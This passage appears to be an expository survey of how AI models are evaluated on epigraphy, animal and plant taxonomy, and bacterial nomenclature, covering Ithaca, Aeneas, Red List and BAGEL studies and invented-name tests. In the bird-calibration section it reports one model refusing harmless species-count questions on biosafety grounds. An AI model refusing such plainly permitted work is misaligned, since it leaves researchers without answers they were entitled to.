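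On a building inscription from Roman Cyprus, for example, the word for "they erected" is followed by a surviving epsilon. The editor continued with "from their own means" and the model with "in year", and a specialist found both plausible. In an inscription from Messene in southern Greece, the model made the same change to the 1991 first edition as a new edition had made in 2012. Scoring the model against the first edition would have counted this improvement as an error.

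### Ithaca, the first system for all three tasks

Ithaca, published by Assael and colleagues in 2022, is a neural network built for Greek inscriptions rather than a conversational model. It takes a damaged text and returns twenty possible restorations, a ranking of 84 possible regions of origin and a distribution over dates between 800 BC and AD 800. The team used 78,608 PHI texts and held out the 7,811 whose identification number ended in 3 as a test set.

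Ithaca's first suggestion was right for 61.8% of the hidden passages, and its top twenty included the right letters for 78.3%. The figures for its predecessor, Pythia, were 32.6% and 53.9%. Ithaca identified the correct region 70.8% of the time. Its dates were on average 29 years outside the historians' range, but the median was only three years, so a minority of large errors accounted for much of the average.

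Two graduate students in ancient history attempted the same restoration task. They got 25% right without Ithaca and 72% with its list of suggestions, which was better than Ithaca on its own. They had seven years of training and could search Ithaca's training texts for parallels, but they averaged 50 restorations in two hours. Assael and colleagues accept that the students weren't established specialists and that this wasn't a direct contest between people and machine. The 25% is best read as a measure of how hard the task is for a trained person working quickly.

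The team also tested Ithaca on a group of Athenian decrees whose dates are disputed. Historians had dated them before 446/5 BC because of the shape of the letter sigma, but more recent work has moved many to the 420s. PHI still gave the older dates. After the team removed the decrees from the training data, Ithaca dated them to 421 BC on average. Its dates were about five years from the revised ones, whereas PHI's were 27 years away. An ordinary test with PHI as the answer key would have marked Ithaca down for agreeing with the newer scholarship, much as a model might lose marks over a revised date in RIC.

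### Aeneas and its study with historians

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and the University of Nottingham released Aeneas, a model for Latin inscriptions. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) says the team combined EDH, EDCS and the Epigraphic Database Roma into a single set of over 176,000 inscriptions. Zhang and colleagues give its length as around 16 million characters, which is far less text than a general language model is trained on.

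Aeneas takes the text of an inscription as input, and also uses a photograph to predict the province. It converts each inscription into a list of numbers that represents its wording, date and origin. Inscriptions with similar numbers are likely parallels, which Aeneas ranks and shows to the historian.

For gaps of up to ten letters, the right restoration was among the Latin model's top twenty suggestions 73% of the time. The figure fell to 58% when the model wasn't told how many letters were missing. It picked the right province out of 62 for 72% of inscriptions, and its dates came within 13 years of the historians' ranges. The Latin and Greek models worked on different texts with different labels, so these results don't show whether Latin is harder to restore than Greek or easier to date.

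AIhub's *AI for the ancient world* (2025) reports that Aeneas does better on periods for which historians have the most evidence and the best-dated stones. This fits the general pattern that models are weaker on rare material.

Twenty-three historians who regularly work with inscriptions took part in the evaluation, which used 60 inscriptions from the test set. They restored, dated and placed the texts first by themselves, then with either the parallels Aeneas had found or both its parallels and its predictions. Working alone, they had a character error rate of 39% in restoration, according to ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings*. Google DeepMind reports that they did best with the parallels and predictions together. They rated the suggested context useful in 90% of cases, according to Scimex's *AI could help us decipher fragmented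 ancient texts*.

The historians were closer to the system's real users than Ithaca's two students had been, and there were many more of them. But because they worked alone first, some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The sample of sixty inscriptions was also small. Assuming a random draw, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Above all, the study measured how much Aeneas helps a historian rather than how much a model knows.

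Scholars disagree about when the emperor Augustus composed the *Res Gestae*, his account of his own achievements. Aeneas gave a distribution of dates with a small peak at 10–1 BC and a larger one at AD 10–20. Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription* quotes Thea Sommerschield, who co-led the project, as calling this modelling of the debate "really exciting". Historians' own dates for similar texts shaped the prediction, so it is weak evidence for either side. The prediction is still useful, but the method used to score Ithaca would reduce the distribution to its average. If a model put 40% of its probability around 5 BC and 60% around AD 15, the average would be about AD 7, a date that neither peak supports.

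Jonathan Prag, an Oxford ancient historian on the team, says in Crossreads' *Aeneas* that answers in this field "are not black and white". A fairer score for dates would credit the probability a model gives to each date that scholars defend.

The release also included a new version of the Greek model, based on Aeneas. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026), in *Stoicheia*, ran the old and new models on the same 3,000 hidden passages from Ithaca's test set. Ithaca got 63.0% right at the first attempt and the Aeneas version got 64.0%. Only the newer model was right on 197 passages, and only the older on 166. These counts give the one-point lead a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so it could be due to chance. Their own model, Stoicheia, reached 74.5%.

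Cullhed and Thörn Cleland also tested all three models on six inscriptions that scholars had edited after the models' training data was complete, so the texts were new to the models. On 4,111 hidden passages, Ithaca scored 48%, the Aeneas version 53% and Stoicheia 64%. The passages come from only six stones, however, and if answers about the same stone had a correlation of just 0.05, they would provide about as much information as 117 independent passages. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. Stoicheia did still beat Ithaca on each of the six stones.

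### General language models on damaged texts

General-purpose models were trained on far more text than Ithaca or Aeneas, but they have mostly done worse at filling gaps. In *Ithaca Revisited*, Locaputo, Brunello and colleagues (2026) compared Ithaca with OpenAI's GPT-5. They gave GPT-5 examples and retrieved material relevant to each inscription, so it didn't have to rely on memory, but Ithaca still outperformed it substantially.

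Locaputo and colleagues also found that Ithaca's performance varied systematically with the size and position of the gap and the origin and subject of the inscription. McGovern and colleagues tested Ithaca on 1,482 inscriptions from a different collection. For gaps of up to ten letters, its top twenty suggestions included the right answer 43% of the time, compared with 78% in its original test. When they extended the range to twenty letters and gave every length equal weight, the figure was 24%.

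Part of that fall comes from how they chose the inscriptions. To make sure the texts were new, they dropped every inscription that shared a run of 25 letters with the PHI data. Stock phrases can easily be that long, so the filter probably removed many of the easiest texts along with the duplicates.

Researchers have tested later general models on other kinds of document. McGovern and colleagues tested three of them on 200 gaps in Greek papyri, mostly everyday records such as receipts and letters. Zhang and colleagues used 1,184 notaries' documents from medieval Bologna, which no model could have learned because nobody had published them. They adapted Aeneas to these documents with further training, and gave DeepSeek V4 Pro worked examples and lists of words that often appear next to the words around the gap.

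| Documents | Model | First suggestion correct, length given | First suggestion correct, length not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek papyri | Apollo Restore | 44.7% | 36.6% |
| Greek papyri | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| Greek papyri | GPT-5.1 | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Bologna documents | Aeneas, retrained | 50.7% | 24.1% |
| Bologna documents | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.4% | 23.9% |

On the Bologna documents, Aeneas scored almost twice as high as DeepSeek when both were given the length of the gap, and practically the same when neither was. One likely reason is that Aeneas processes text letter by letter, whereas a general model processes it in larger fragments and has difficulty producing an exact number of letters. Much of Aeneas's lead may therefore come from its ability to use the length rather than from better knowledge of Latin.

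The results on papyri suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Apollo Restore kept a large lead when nobody supplied the length, and McGovern and colleagues say that the general models did follow the length they were given. Apollo Restore had also trained on around 600 million words of Greek, while Aeneas was retrained on fewer than a thousand Bologna documents. Training on a large body of relevant text seems to give a specialised model an advantage that instructions alone can't give a general model.

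Nobody appears to have published results on stone inscriptions for the leading general models of late 2026. These models have improved quickly on other tests, so the margins in the table may already be out of date.

### Sorting and encoding inscriptions

Epigraphers have also tried general models on more routine work, and several presented results through Epigraphy.info, an international network for digital epigraphy. *What Have the Machines Ever Done for Us?* describes preliminary work in which ChatGPT and Claude sorted Greek inscriptions by type. Both models did this well when a text still had a recognisable formula, such as the opening of a decree or an invocation in a dedication. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to sort PHI's texts in bulk, but it is weak evidence of how the models would handle badly broken stones, where a specialist's help would be most valuable.

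Other projects have used models to convert transcriptions into EpiDoc, a standard format that uses machine-readable tags to mark which letters are lost, restored or abbreviated. According to *Using AI to Encode Inscriptions*, encoding an inscription by hand takes 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, the EDCS texts from Africa Proconsularis would take at least 16,700 hours. The project found ordinary pattern-matching software surprisingly inconsistent and built a tool around Claude that did the conversion fairly accurately.

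Ogawa compared three models on 69 inscriptions from Uthina, using EDH's encoded editions as the answer key, and presented the results at a workshop in Graz in March 2026. Each model received a link to the EpiDoc guidelines and a basic outline of the format, either with or without examples. Gemini 3 Flash needed the least help, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT 5.2 benefited more from the examples. In one text, Claude failed to tag a restored *t* in the abbreviation for "tribunician", although the transcription had it in square brackets. Gemini's version of the same text matched EDH's exactly.

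The ranking isn't stable. The workshop abstract, also called *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automatic Generation of EpiDoc TEI*, covers an earlier round with nine inscriptions and older models, in which GPT-5 did best overall. The total score weighted content at 50%, structure at 30% and the details inside the tags at 20%, and a different weighting could have changed the order. Ogawa also found inconsistencies in EDH's encoded editions, which means the answer key needs checking too, because a model could tag a restoration correctly and still lose marks.

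### Stored knowledge, inference and formatting

These tasks measure different abilities, and few of them measure knowledge of rare facts.

| Task | Where the answer key comes from | What success mainly shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in part of a stock phrase | Surviving letters | Knowledge of common formulas |
| Fill in a name that the context doesn't reveal | Surviving letters | Memory of that inscription, or a lucky guess |
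| Give the region and date of a text | Scholars' judgements | Inference from names, titles and wording |
| Identify the type of inscription | Scholars' judgements | Recognition of formulas |
| Convert a transcription to EpiDoc | An existing encoded edition | Formatting |
| Answer a question about an inscription without its text | A database entry | Stored knowledge |

Many Latin epitaphs begin *Dis Manibus*, "to the spirits of the dead", and a model that has learned the phrase can complete it on a stone that wasn't in its training data. Brunello and colleagues note that the name of the deceased, which usually comes in the middle, is much harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast in the Bologna documents. The retrained Aeneas correctly restored 68% of gaps in the formal opening sections but only 41% in the notaries' brief summaries, which vary more and were rarer in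 its training data. An overall restoration score therefore depends on how many of the test's gaps fall in formulas.

Hiding names would come closer to testing memory, although some can be deduced. A tax receipt from Berenike in Egypt was missing the name of the official who issued it, Germanos, but a reader could recover the name because he had also signed the receipt. Before hiding a name, a program should check that it doesn't appear elsewhere in the text. Even then, few people who know a tombstone could recite it letter by letter, so a model that fails may know a lot about the inscription.

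Translation has a different drawback in that it tests command of a language, as with the Palmyrene tombstone in Humanity's Last Exam, and someone usually has to judge whether the wording is acceptable.

The most direct way to test stored knowledge is to give the model an inscription's reference number without its text. Assael and colleagues illustrate restoration with *IG* II² 116, a decree from the Acropolis that records an alliance between Athens and the Thessalian federation. Six letters of the word for "alliance" are missing, and Ithaca relied on the nearby words "Athenians" and "Thessalians" to restore them. A closed-book question could be "With whom did Athens make the alliance recorded in *IG* II² 116?", which gives no hint of Thessaly. PHI could supply many such questions, if a program first checked that each answer was outside the square brackets.

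## Animal and plant taxonomy: answers that change with the checklist

Taxonomists distinguish between a name, which somebody published in a particular place and year, and a species, whose limits are a matter of judgement. Epigraphers similarly distinguish the letters on a stone from the letters an editor proposes. Anyone with a good library can check when a name was published. But biologists may redraw the limits of a species whenever they collect more specimens or sequence more DNA, and the correct name for an animal can change as a result.

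### Names, types and synonyms

A scientific name has two parts. The green treefrog of the south-eastern United States is *Dryophytes cinereus*. *Dryophytes* is the genus, a group of closely related species, and *cinereus* is the epithet, which identifies one species within that genus. Genera belong to families, families to orders, orders to classes and classes to phyla.

Anyone who names a new species today must publish a description and designate a *type specimen*, usually one preserved animal or plant in a public collection. The name applies to whichever species that specimen belongs to, however broadly or narrowly later biologists define that species. If biologists decide that two named species are one, the combined species contains both type specimens. The international rules normally give it the older name, and the newer name becomes a *synonym*.

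Other synonyms arise when biologists move a species to a different genus. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* that the green treefrog was *Hyla cinerea* until 2016. The old and new names have the same type specimen, so they must refer to the same species. Names with different type specimens are synonyms only as long as biologists think the specimens belong to the same species.

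The full citation of a plant name records some of this history. In the dandelion name *Taraxacum euryphyllum* (Dahlst.) Hjelt, the brackets show that Dahlstedt published the epithet first and Hjelt later gave it its present position. The question "Who first published the epithet *euryphyllum* for this dandelion?" therefore has a recorded answer. Whether the plant should count as a separate species is a matter of judgement, because specialists separate dandelions by small differences that another botanist might ignore.

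### Who keeps the checklists

A checklist lists the species its editors accept and treats other published names as synonyms of them. For plants, the Royal Botanic Gardens at Kew runs Plants of the World Online, and the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh coordinates the World Flora Online Plant List. The International Plant Names Index records where and when botanists published each name, but its editors do not choose which names to accept. Ornithologists use the IOC World Bird List, among others, and FishBase covers fish. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international data network, combines many such lists into one "backbone" taxonomy for all living things.

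These lists sometimes contradict each other. *A cross-domain tropical species dataset with Chinese vernacular names* (2026) describes using a weighted vote among sources when Plants of the World Online treats a name as a synonym of one species and GBIF treats it as a synonym of another. People review the commercially important cases and any that remain unresolved. The vote is a sensible way to choose the one name each row of the dataset needs, but it doesn't show which botanists are right. A test that accepted only the winning name would penalise a model for following the other list.

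A name can also have several accepted equivalents within one list, usually because biologists have split the group it once covered. Rayeed and colleagues counted 75,315 such names in a copy of GBIF's backbone taxonomy.

### When one elephant became two

The African elephants are an example of how splitting a species affects an answer key. The zoologist Paul Matschie gave the forest elephant of central and west Africa the epithet *cyclotis* in 1900. Many zoologists later treated it as a subspecies of the African elephant, *Loxodonta africana*, until genetic evidence persuaded most of them that it was a separate species. The major checklists changed at different times.

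| List and date | African species accepted | What *Loxodonta africana* means |
|---|---|---|
| *Mammal Species of the World*, 2005 | Two | The savanna elephant |
| IUCN Red List, 2008 | One | All African elephants |
| IUCN Red List, 2021 | Two | The savanna elephant |

The IUCN Red List, from the International Union for Conservation of Nature, gives each species it assesses a category of extinction risk. In 2008 it listed *Loxodonta africana* as Vulnerable. In 2021 it listed the savanna elephant, under the same name, as Endangered and the forest elephant as Critically Endangered. The answer to "What is the Red List category of *Loxodonta africana*?" therefore depends on the date. A table of synonyms can't solve this problem, because the name stayed the same but no longer includes the forest elephant.

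A better question would be "Which category did the IUCN Red List give *Loxodonta africana* in its 2021 assessment?" The test's makers would save a dated copy of the list for the answer key, as with the coin catalogues, and could mark the 2008 answer, "Vulnerable", as outdated.

Naming the checklist makes a question fair but slightly changes what it tests. A model may answer many questions about elephants correctly but be unable to report what changed between two editions of a database. Researchers can separate these abilities by marking the same replies against an old and a new edition of the checklist. If the replies match the old edition much more often on species whose entries have changed, the model's information is probably out of date. If they match neither edition, the model probably never learned the facts.

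### How many errors are only outdated names?

Rayeed and colleagues measured the effect of outdated names using 100,000 photographs of animals and plants from ten groups. They asked 18 general open-weight models to name each organism at several ranks, from phylum to species, and also ran a specialised image classifier, BioCLIP-2, in two configurations. They marked every answer twice, first requiring the current name and then also accepting names that GBIF treats as synonyms.

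| Rank asked for | Current name only | Synonyms accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| Class | 57.8% | 65.8% |
| Family | 42.1% | 42.5% |
| Genus | 29.2% | 29.5% |
| Full scientific name | 16.5% | 17.2% |

Most of the gain at class level came from reptiles. GBIF has replaced the class Reptilia with four other classes, so a model that called a lizard a reptile was marked wrong under the strict rule. At species level the gain was less than one percentage point, so outdated names explain very little of the models' failure. Stronger models might gain more, because a model has to recognise a species before it can give an outdated name for it.

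Accepting synonyms can lead to wrong answers being marked correct. The lizards' current class is Squamata, but Reptilia is a synonym of both Squamata and Crocodylia. A program could therefore treat all three names as equivalent and give a model credit for placing a lizard in Crocodylia. Rayeed and colleagues avoided this by checking only whether the model's answer was the correct current name or a synonym of it.

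They also found that accuracy was 50% for the third of groups with the most images in the source collection and 19% for the third with the fewest. This doesn't prove, as they say it does, that a species' prevalence in training data determines how hard it is to identify, because rare groups may also be harder to tell apart in a photograph. Nobody audited the answer key for these questions either, and specialists do misidentify specimens.

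*FishNet++* (2025) tested whether an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, could translate between the common and scientific names of species without photographs. The model succeeded with 3.6% of the 35,133 fish species taken from FishBase, compared with 40.0% of the species in a standard collection of bird photographs. The bird collection has only 200 categories, many of them familiar North American species, whereas the fish list includes thousands of species that hardly anyone writes about. The gap therefore does not show that the model knows birds in general better than fish.

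### The Red List study

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, Uryu (2025) tested a wider range of facts about 21,955 species that IUCN had reassessed in 2022 and 2023. In August 2025, five models answered without searching the web: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Uryu left out models designed for step-by-step reasoning because the study was about general knowledge.

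The multiple-choice classification task covered the ranks from kingdom to family. The models averaged 98.0% when the wrong options were random and 91.8% when they were close relatives, for an overall average of 94.9%. They did much worse when asked for a species' Red List category, averaging 27.2%. With partial credit, they scored 45.6% on the countries where a species lives and 46.4% on the threats it faces.

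A program that always gave the most common category would have scored 32.2%. The models' average for categories was five points lower, although Uryu writes that they did better than this baseline. GPT-4.1 did beat it, with 42.8%, which means the other four averaged about 23%.

The detailed figures for threats can't all be right. Uryu reports that 90.3% of replies included at least one correct threat and that replies contained 1.7 false threats on average. These figures imply that, on average, at least 31% of the threats in a reply were correct, but Uryu reports 4.2%. The headline score for threats therefore deserves little weight.

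#### Weak reasoning, or missing facts?

Uryu attributes the gap between 94.9% and 27.2% to weak reasoning. Red List assessors apply numerical thresholds to evidence about a species' population and range, and Uryu argues that language models retrieve stable facts well but are bad at this sort of judgement. All five models showed the gap, even though the instructions for the category task included worked examples. Uryu concludes that the gap reflects a limit of the models' architecture and not just a lack of data.

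But the two tasks also differ because a model can often classify a species it has never encountered from the genus in its name. Anyone who knows that *Hieracium*, the hawkweeds, belongs to the daisy family can assign thousands of species to the right family. A hawkweed's conservation status can't be inferred from its name, and few documents may mention it. The 94.9% therefore partly measures knowledge of genera, which are far fewer and better known than species.

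The multiple-choice format also helped. On *AgriTaxon*, a test that uses photographs of 7,432 crops, livestock, pests and weeds, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was right 82.5% of the time when it could choose from a list, but only 51.2% when it had to produce the name itself. The 51.2% includes common names and synonyms; exact matches alone came to 44.0%.

Some of the wrong categories may also be outdated. Every species in Uryu's sample had a new assessment in 2022 or 2023, and the training data of the four models with a stated cutoff ended between December 2023 and January 2025. If an assessment changed a species' category, most of the text about that species probably still gave the previous one. Uryu's results don't separate species whose category changed from the rest, so they can't show how common this was.

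A fairer test of reasoning would give the model the evidence. Under one of IUCN's criteria, a species is Vulnerable if its population has fallen by at least 30% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, Endangered if by at least 50%, and Critically Endangered if by at least 80%. A researcher could state that a species has declined by 55% over that period and ask for the category. If a model answered "Endangered" but failed when given only the species' name, it would be lacking facts rather than the ability to reason. Without such a comparison, rarity and question format explain the failures at least as well as a limit on reasoning does. A study that excluded reasoning models is also weak evidence about what language models cannot do.

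#### The bias towards well-known animals

Uryu also compared groups of species. The table shows the ones for which the study reports both scores.

| Group | Species | Classification | Red List category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 193 | 95.4% | 50.8% |
| Birds | 1,223 | 93.9% | 36.4% |
| Fishes | 5,055 | 94.9% | 34.4% |
| Amphibians | 3,187 | 97.1% | 33.5% |
| Plants | 9,800 | 95.1% | 19.3% |

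The models did worst at classifying fungi (87.5%) and invertebrates (89.1%). They scored 53.5% on the countries where vertebrates live but only 16.7% on those where fungi live. This broadly fits the pattern of long-tail knowledge, since people write much more about vertebrates than about fungi. But the amount written about a group doesn't explain every result. The models classified amphibians more accurately than mammals or birds, and also did better on amphibians' countries than on mammals' (59.2% against 51.0%). Uryu suggests that many amphibians have small, well-defined ranges, which would make their countries easier to identify.

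The differences in Red List scores need more caution. The models correctly classified 49.1% of Data Deficient species, a category IUCN uses when it has too little information to judge the risk of extinction, but only 9% of Near Threatened species. A group with many Data Deficient species could therefore score well regardless of how famous its species are. Comparing each group's score with the score from always choosing its most common category would help separate the effect of fame from that of the mix of categories.

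"Data Deficient" also complicates the scoring of abstentions. A model might choose it to abstain, and the answer key would mark this as correct whenever experts had too little data to assess the species. The instructions should offer "I don't know" as a separate reply.

### BAGEL: nearly 12,000 questions about animals

*BAGEL* (Shen, Hagiwara and colleagues, 2026) covers many other facts about animals. GPT-4o-mini wrote its 11,852 multiple-choice questions from four sources. In a closed-book test of 13 models, GPT-5.4 scored 76.0% overall and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.9%.

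| Source | Subject | Questions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | General facts about species | 1,927 | 89.9% | 93.1% |
| bioRxiv | Results of new research papers | 2,183 | 94.4% | 91.1% |
| Global Biotic Interactions | Which species eat, infect or visit which | 3,500 | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Xeno-canto | Animal sounds, described in words | 4,242 | 59.3% | 56.0% |

On the 268 Wikipedia questions about taxonomy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 92.9%. These results provide little evidence of what the models know about rare species. The team left out Wikipedia articles with fewer than 1,000 characters, which removed many of the least documented animals, and the published scores aren't broken down by rarity or animal group.

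On questions about interactions between species, GPT-5.4 was right 90.9% of the time when asked what kind of relationship two species have, but only 56.1% of the time when asked to identify one of the species. General knowledge of biology is often enough to answer the first kind of question, but the second usually depends on a particular fact.

But some questions of the second kind have more than one good answer. One asks which animal is likely to host the parasitic worm *Pearsonema plica* and offers the raccoon, black bear, wolf and bobcat. The answer key accepts only the raccoon, because that was the host in the record used to create the question. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that several options can be defensible when a parasite has many hosts. In their manual review, they also found questions that offered both a species and one of its subspecies. They don't estimate how common such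 faults are.

A wrong option can also be an outdated name for the correct species. A question about the Andean flamingo has *Phoenicoparrus andinus* as its answer and *Phoenicopterus andinus*, the bird's original scientific name, as a wrong option. A model that chose the older name would have identified the right species but scored nothing. A program could prevent this by looking up every wrong option in a checklist and rejecting synonyms of the answer.

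The low scores on animal sounds are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini wrote those questions and their answers after looking at a spectrogram, a picture of a recording's frequencies over time, so some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the answer key. In the first release, option B was correct for 76% of these questions, so a program that always chose B would have scored higher than any model does now. The team has since shuffled the options.

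### A plant test with a deliberate long tail

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Long-Tail Plant Taxonomic Knowledge with PTTB-600* (2026) describes a test designed to separate common knowledge from rare knowledge. One botanist drafted 600 questions in Chinese, and three others with doctorates in plant taxonomy reviewed them. In May 2026 the team tested 31 models on the questions, counting different settings of the same model separately.

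| Questions | Number | Scores of the six best models |
|---|---|---|
| General botany | 200 | At least 98.5% |
| Ordinary specialised knowledge | 300 | 97–99% |
| Long tail | 100 | 63–90% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first in the long-tail section with 90%, ahead of Grok 4-20 (71%) and GPT-5.5 (69%). Because the botanists picked these questions to be difficult, the scores don't estimate how much of plant taxonomy a model knows. The format made the questions harder still, since the model had to write every answer, usually a genus, with no options to choose from.

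Many of the hardest questions gave a few features of a plant and asked for its genus. All 31 models failed to identify *Ostericum*, a genus in the carrot family, from its persistent calyx teeth and the nearly equal, thread-like ribs on its fruit. Thirty failed to identify *Mosla*, a genus in the mint family, from its two stamens and linear staminodes (sterile stamens). A typical wrong answer was *Salvia*, which also has two fertile stamens. The botanists took these clues from identification keys in the *Flora of China*. A reader of such a key reaches the final clues only after earlier steps have ruled out other genera, so these clues may be less decisive on their own. When every model misses a question, a specialist should check whether another plant also fits.

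The team handled disagreements between authorities well. Where the answer depends on the source, they recorded which classification they adopted and which other answers they accept, so another botanist can see why an answer counts as correct and update it when opinion changes.

The test is also relevant to Uryu's claim about reasoning. The team compared 11 models with their "thinking" mode on and off, and each got 20 to 65 more questions right with it on, mostly specialised and long-tail ones. Extra reasoning can evidently help a model find or reconstruct a rare name, so a poor score without it doesn't show a fixed limit on what a model can answer.

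### Asking models how sure they are

None of these tests measures calibration, but a researcher can measure it simply with questions about bird classification. The researcher asks how many species a genus, family or order contains and requests low, middle and high estimates. Suppose the model assigns a 10% chance that the true number is below the low estimate and a 10% chance that it is above the high one. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the true numbers should lie between those two estimates.

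Some errors show up even without an answer key. A genus can't have more species than the family that contains it. If a model gives a middle estimate of 40 species for a genus and 35 for its family in separate conversations, at least one answer must be wrong, whichever checklist is correct.

In a small informal trial in 2026, six OpenAI and Anthropic models were each given 54 such questions, with version 15.2 of the IOC World Bird List as the answer key. The questions covered some bird groups with stable classifications and others whose classifications ornithologists still dispute. Some of the models gave inconsistent answers, but the trial was too small to rank the best ones. With 54 questions, the share of true numbers that fell inside a model's ranges would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, even if the model were perfectly calibrated. Telling two of the stronger models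 apart would have taken over 3,000 questions, more than the total number of bird genera, families and orders.

The models had no information about which checklist would supply the answers, so for disputed groups, a narrow range that misses the IOC's figure might contain another checklist's. A seventh model, Claude Fable 5, refused to answer on biosafety grounds. A test should count such refusals separately from admissions of ignorance.

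### Invented plant names

Models can also produce scientific names that nobody has ever published. Around December 2024, botanists at the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh asked what they call version 3 of ChatGPT for the scientific names of thirty British plants in the daisy family, many of them obscure hawkweeds and dandelions. They concluded that it had made up more than half of the names. It invented names even after they told it not to.

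ChatGPT gave the correct name for Shoolbred's hawkweed, *Hieracium shoolbredii*. For the Beacons hawkweed, it gave *Hieracium beaconsense*, a name that has never existed, instead of *Hieracium breconicola*. For the fleshy-leaved hawkweed, it wrote "Hieracium fleshy-leaved".

Other invented names happened to match real ones. ChatGPT called the wide-stalked dandelion *Taraxacum platycarpum*, apparently because *platy-* suggests width, but that name belongs to a species from Japan and Korea. To catch this error, a program has to check that the name refers to the right plant as well as that it exists. A checklist that includes common names makes this possible.

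The botanists say that this was not a serious assessment, and newer models have long since overtaken the one they tested. A more recent paper, *Assessing ChatGPT for taxonomic and floristic studies* (Peregrym, Kozak and colleagues, 2026), tested ChatGPT on plants from several continents and found frequent misidentifications, inconsistent treatment of synonyms and invented publications. ChatGPT was more reliable at identifying a plant's genus than at distinguishing closely related species.

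The Edinburgh team worries mainly about what happens to the invented names afterwards. They began their test after noticing gardeners discussing seeds of a supposed new species of poppy, *Meconopsis jiajinshanensis*. They traced the name to Google's automatic translation of a Chinese website. The site gave the correct name, *Meconopsis balangensis* var. *atrata*, but the software had turned the plant's Chinese common name into a Latin-looking one. People then began to use it as a real scientific name.

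Taxonomists who write a full account of a plant group have to trace every name in the literature to its original publication, including the mistaken ones. The Edinburgh botanists call mistaken names that keep returning "zombie names". They keep these names in the World Flora Online Plant List so that they can recognise them the next time they appear. They fear that reports written with AI will add thousands more, which could become training material for later models.

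This would also affect tests that use the databases, because a marking program could accept an invented name as correct if it had entered a checklist as a synonym. It is difficult to prove that a plant name is false. Plants, unlike bacteria, have no official global register of names, so a name missing from every public database may still appear in an old book or journal. The Edinburgh team thinks such a register is now inevitable, although taxonomists have resisted the idea for years.

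## Bacteria: real names, invented names and admitting ignorance

Bacteriologists can usually prove that a bacterial name has never existed, whereas botanists find this hard to do for plant names. The rules for naming bacteria give a name no standing until someone has published it in a prescribed way, and a public register lists the names that qualify. A researcher can therefore invent a name, confirm that it is not in the register and ask a language model about it. The question has no true answer, so the model should decline to give one.

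### How a bacterial name becomes official

*International Code of Nomenclature of Prokaryotes. Prokaryotic Code (2025 Revision)* (Oren, Arahal and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules for naming bacteria and archaea, the two groups of organisms whose cells have no nucleus. A name has "no claim to recognition" unless it is *validly published*. It must be in Latin form, and anyone proposing one today must explain its derivation. Preprints and a paper's supplementary files do not count as publication.

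Biologists can describe a new species in the *International Journal of Systematic and Evolutionary Microbiology*, or publish elsewhere and ask the journal to add the name to one of its validation lists. Oren and Göker (2026) explain in *Validation list no. 231* that biologists must also show that two public culture collections in different countries hold the type strain, a living culture that serves the same purpose as an animal's type specimen. A listed name becomes valid on the day the list appears, which may be long after the original paper.

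The register is the List of Prokaryotic Names with Standing in Nomenclature (LPSN), which the German culture collection DSMZ maintains. It listed about 27,400 validly published species names in March 2026, up from 20,000 in August 2020.

A name's absence from LPSN is strong but not conclusive evidence that the name is not valid. According to LPSN's *Frequently asked questions* (2024), the editors may not have added a recent name yet, and they don't promise to include every name that botanists have given to cyanobacteria, which also come under the botanical rules. They may also have left out a name that somebody proposed without publishing it validly. A model could have read about any of these names, so test makers should record the date of their search and check a second database.

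A missing name also doesn't mean that no such bacterium exists. In *TYGS and LPSN*, Meier-Kolthoff, Carbasse and colleagues (2022) cite estimates of 0.8 to 1.6 million species, only about 1% of which have a valid name. Taxonomists add more than a thousand names a year and could eventually choose one that a test maker had invented.

As with plants and animals, classifying bacteria is still a matter of judgement. *Klebsiella terrigena* and *Raoultella terrigena* are both valid names for the same species, so asking a model whether a name exists is a much safer test than asking which name is right.

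### Two hundred invented species

In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) used invented names to test whether models recognise what they don't know. They made fifty names with each of four methods.

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Amber Field |
| Two invented Latin-style words | *Solispira lumina* |
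| Real genus, invented epithet | *Mycobacterium ferrum* |
| Invented genus, real epithet | *Temporibacter coli* |

The team's website, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, gives *Luminaricella splendens* as an example of an invented name that follows all the rules. It reports that the Latin-looking names are absent from LPSN, the American NCBI database and other registers.

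The researchers asked each model to rate its own knowledge of a species as limited, moderate or extensive, rather than asking for facts about the species. They used three versions of the question. The shortest offered only those three ratings. The other two also allowed "NA" and told the model to choose it if the species was not real or the model had no information about it. The longest version defined the ratings in detail, for example by the number of scientific articles about a species.

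A small model, Llama 3 8B, claimed some knowledge of 98% of the invented species with the shortest version and 74% with the longest. Larger models such as GPT-4 did so for 1.5% with the shortest and none with the longest. The team then gave the longest version to 57 models released between 2023 and 2025, none of which could search the web. Of about 11,400 replies, 66% were "NA" and 34% claimed some knowledge.

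GPT-5-nano did best, answering "NA" for 99.5% of the names, followed by GPT-5 with 97.5% and Grok 4 with 96%. Llama 3.2 3B did so for only 8%. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 differ by four names out of 200, which is too few to rank one above the other.

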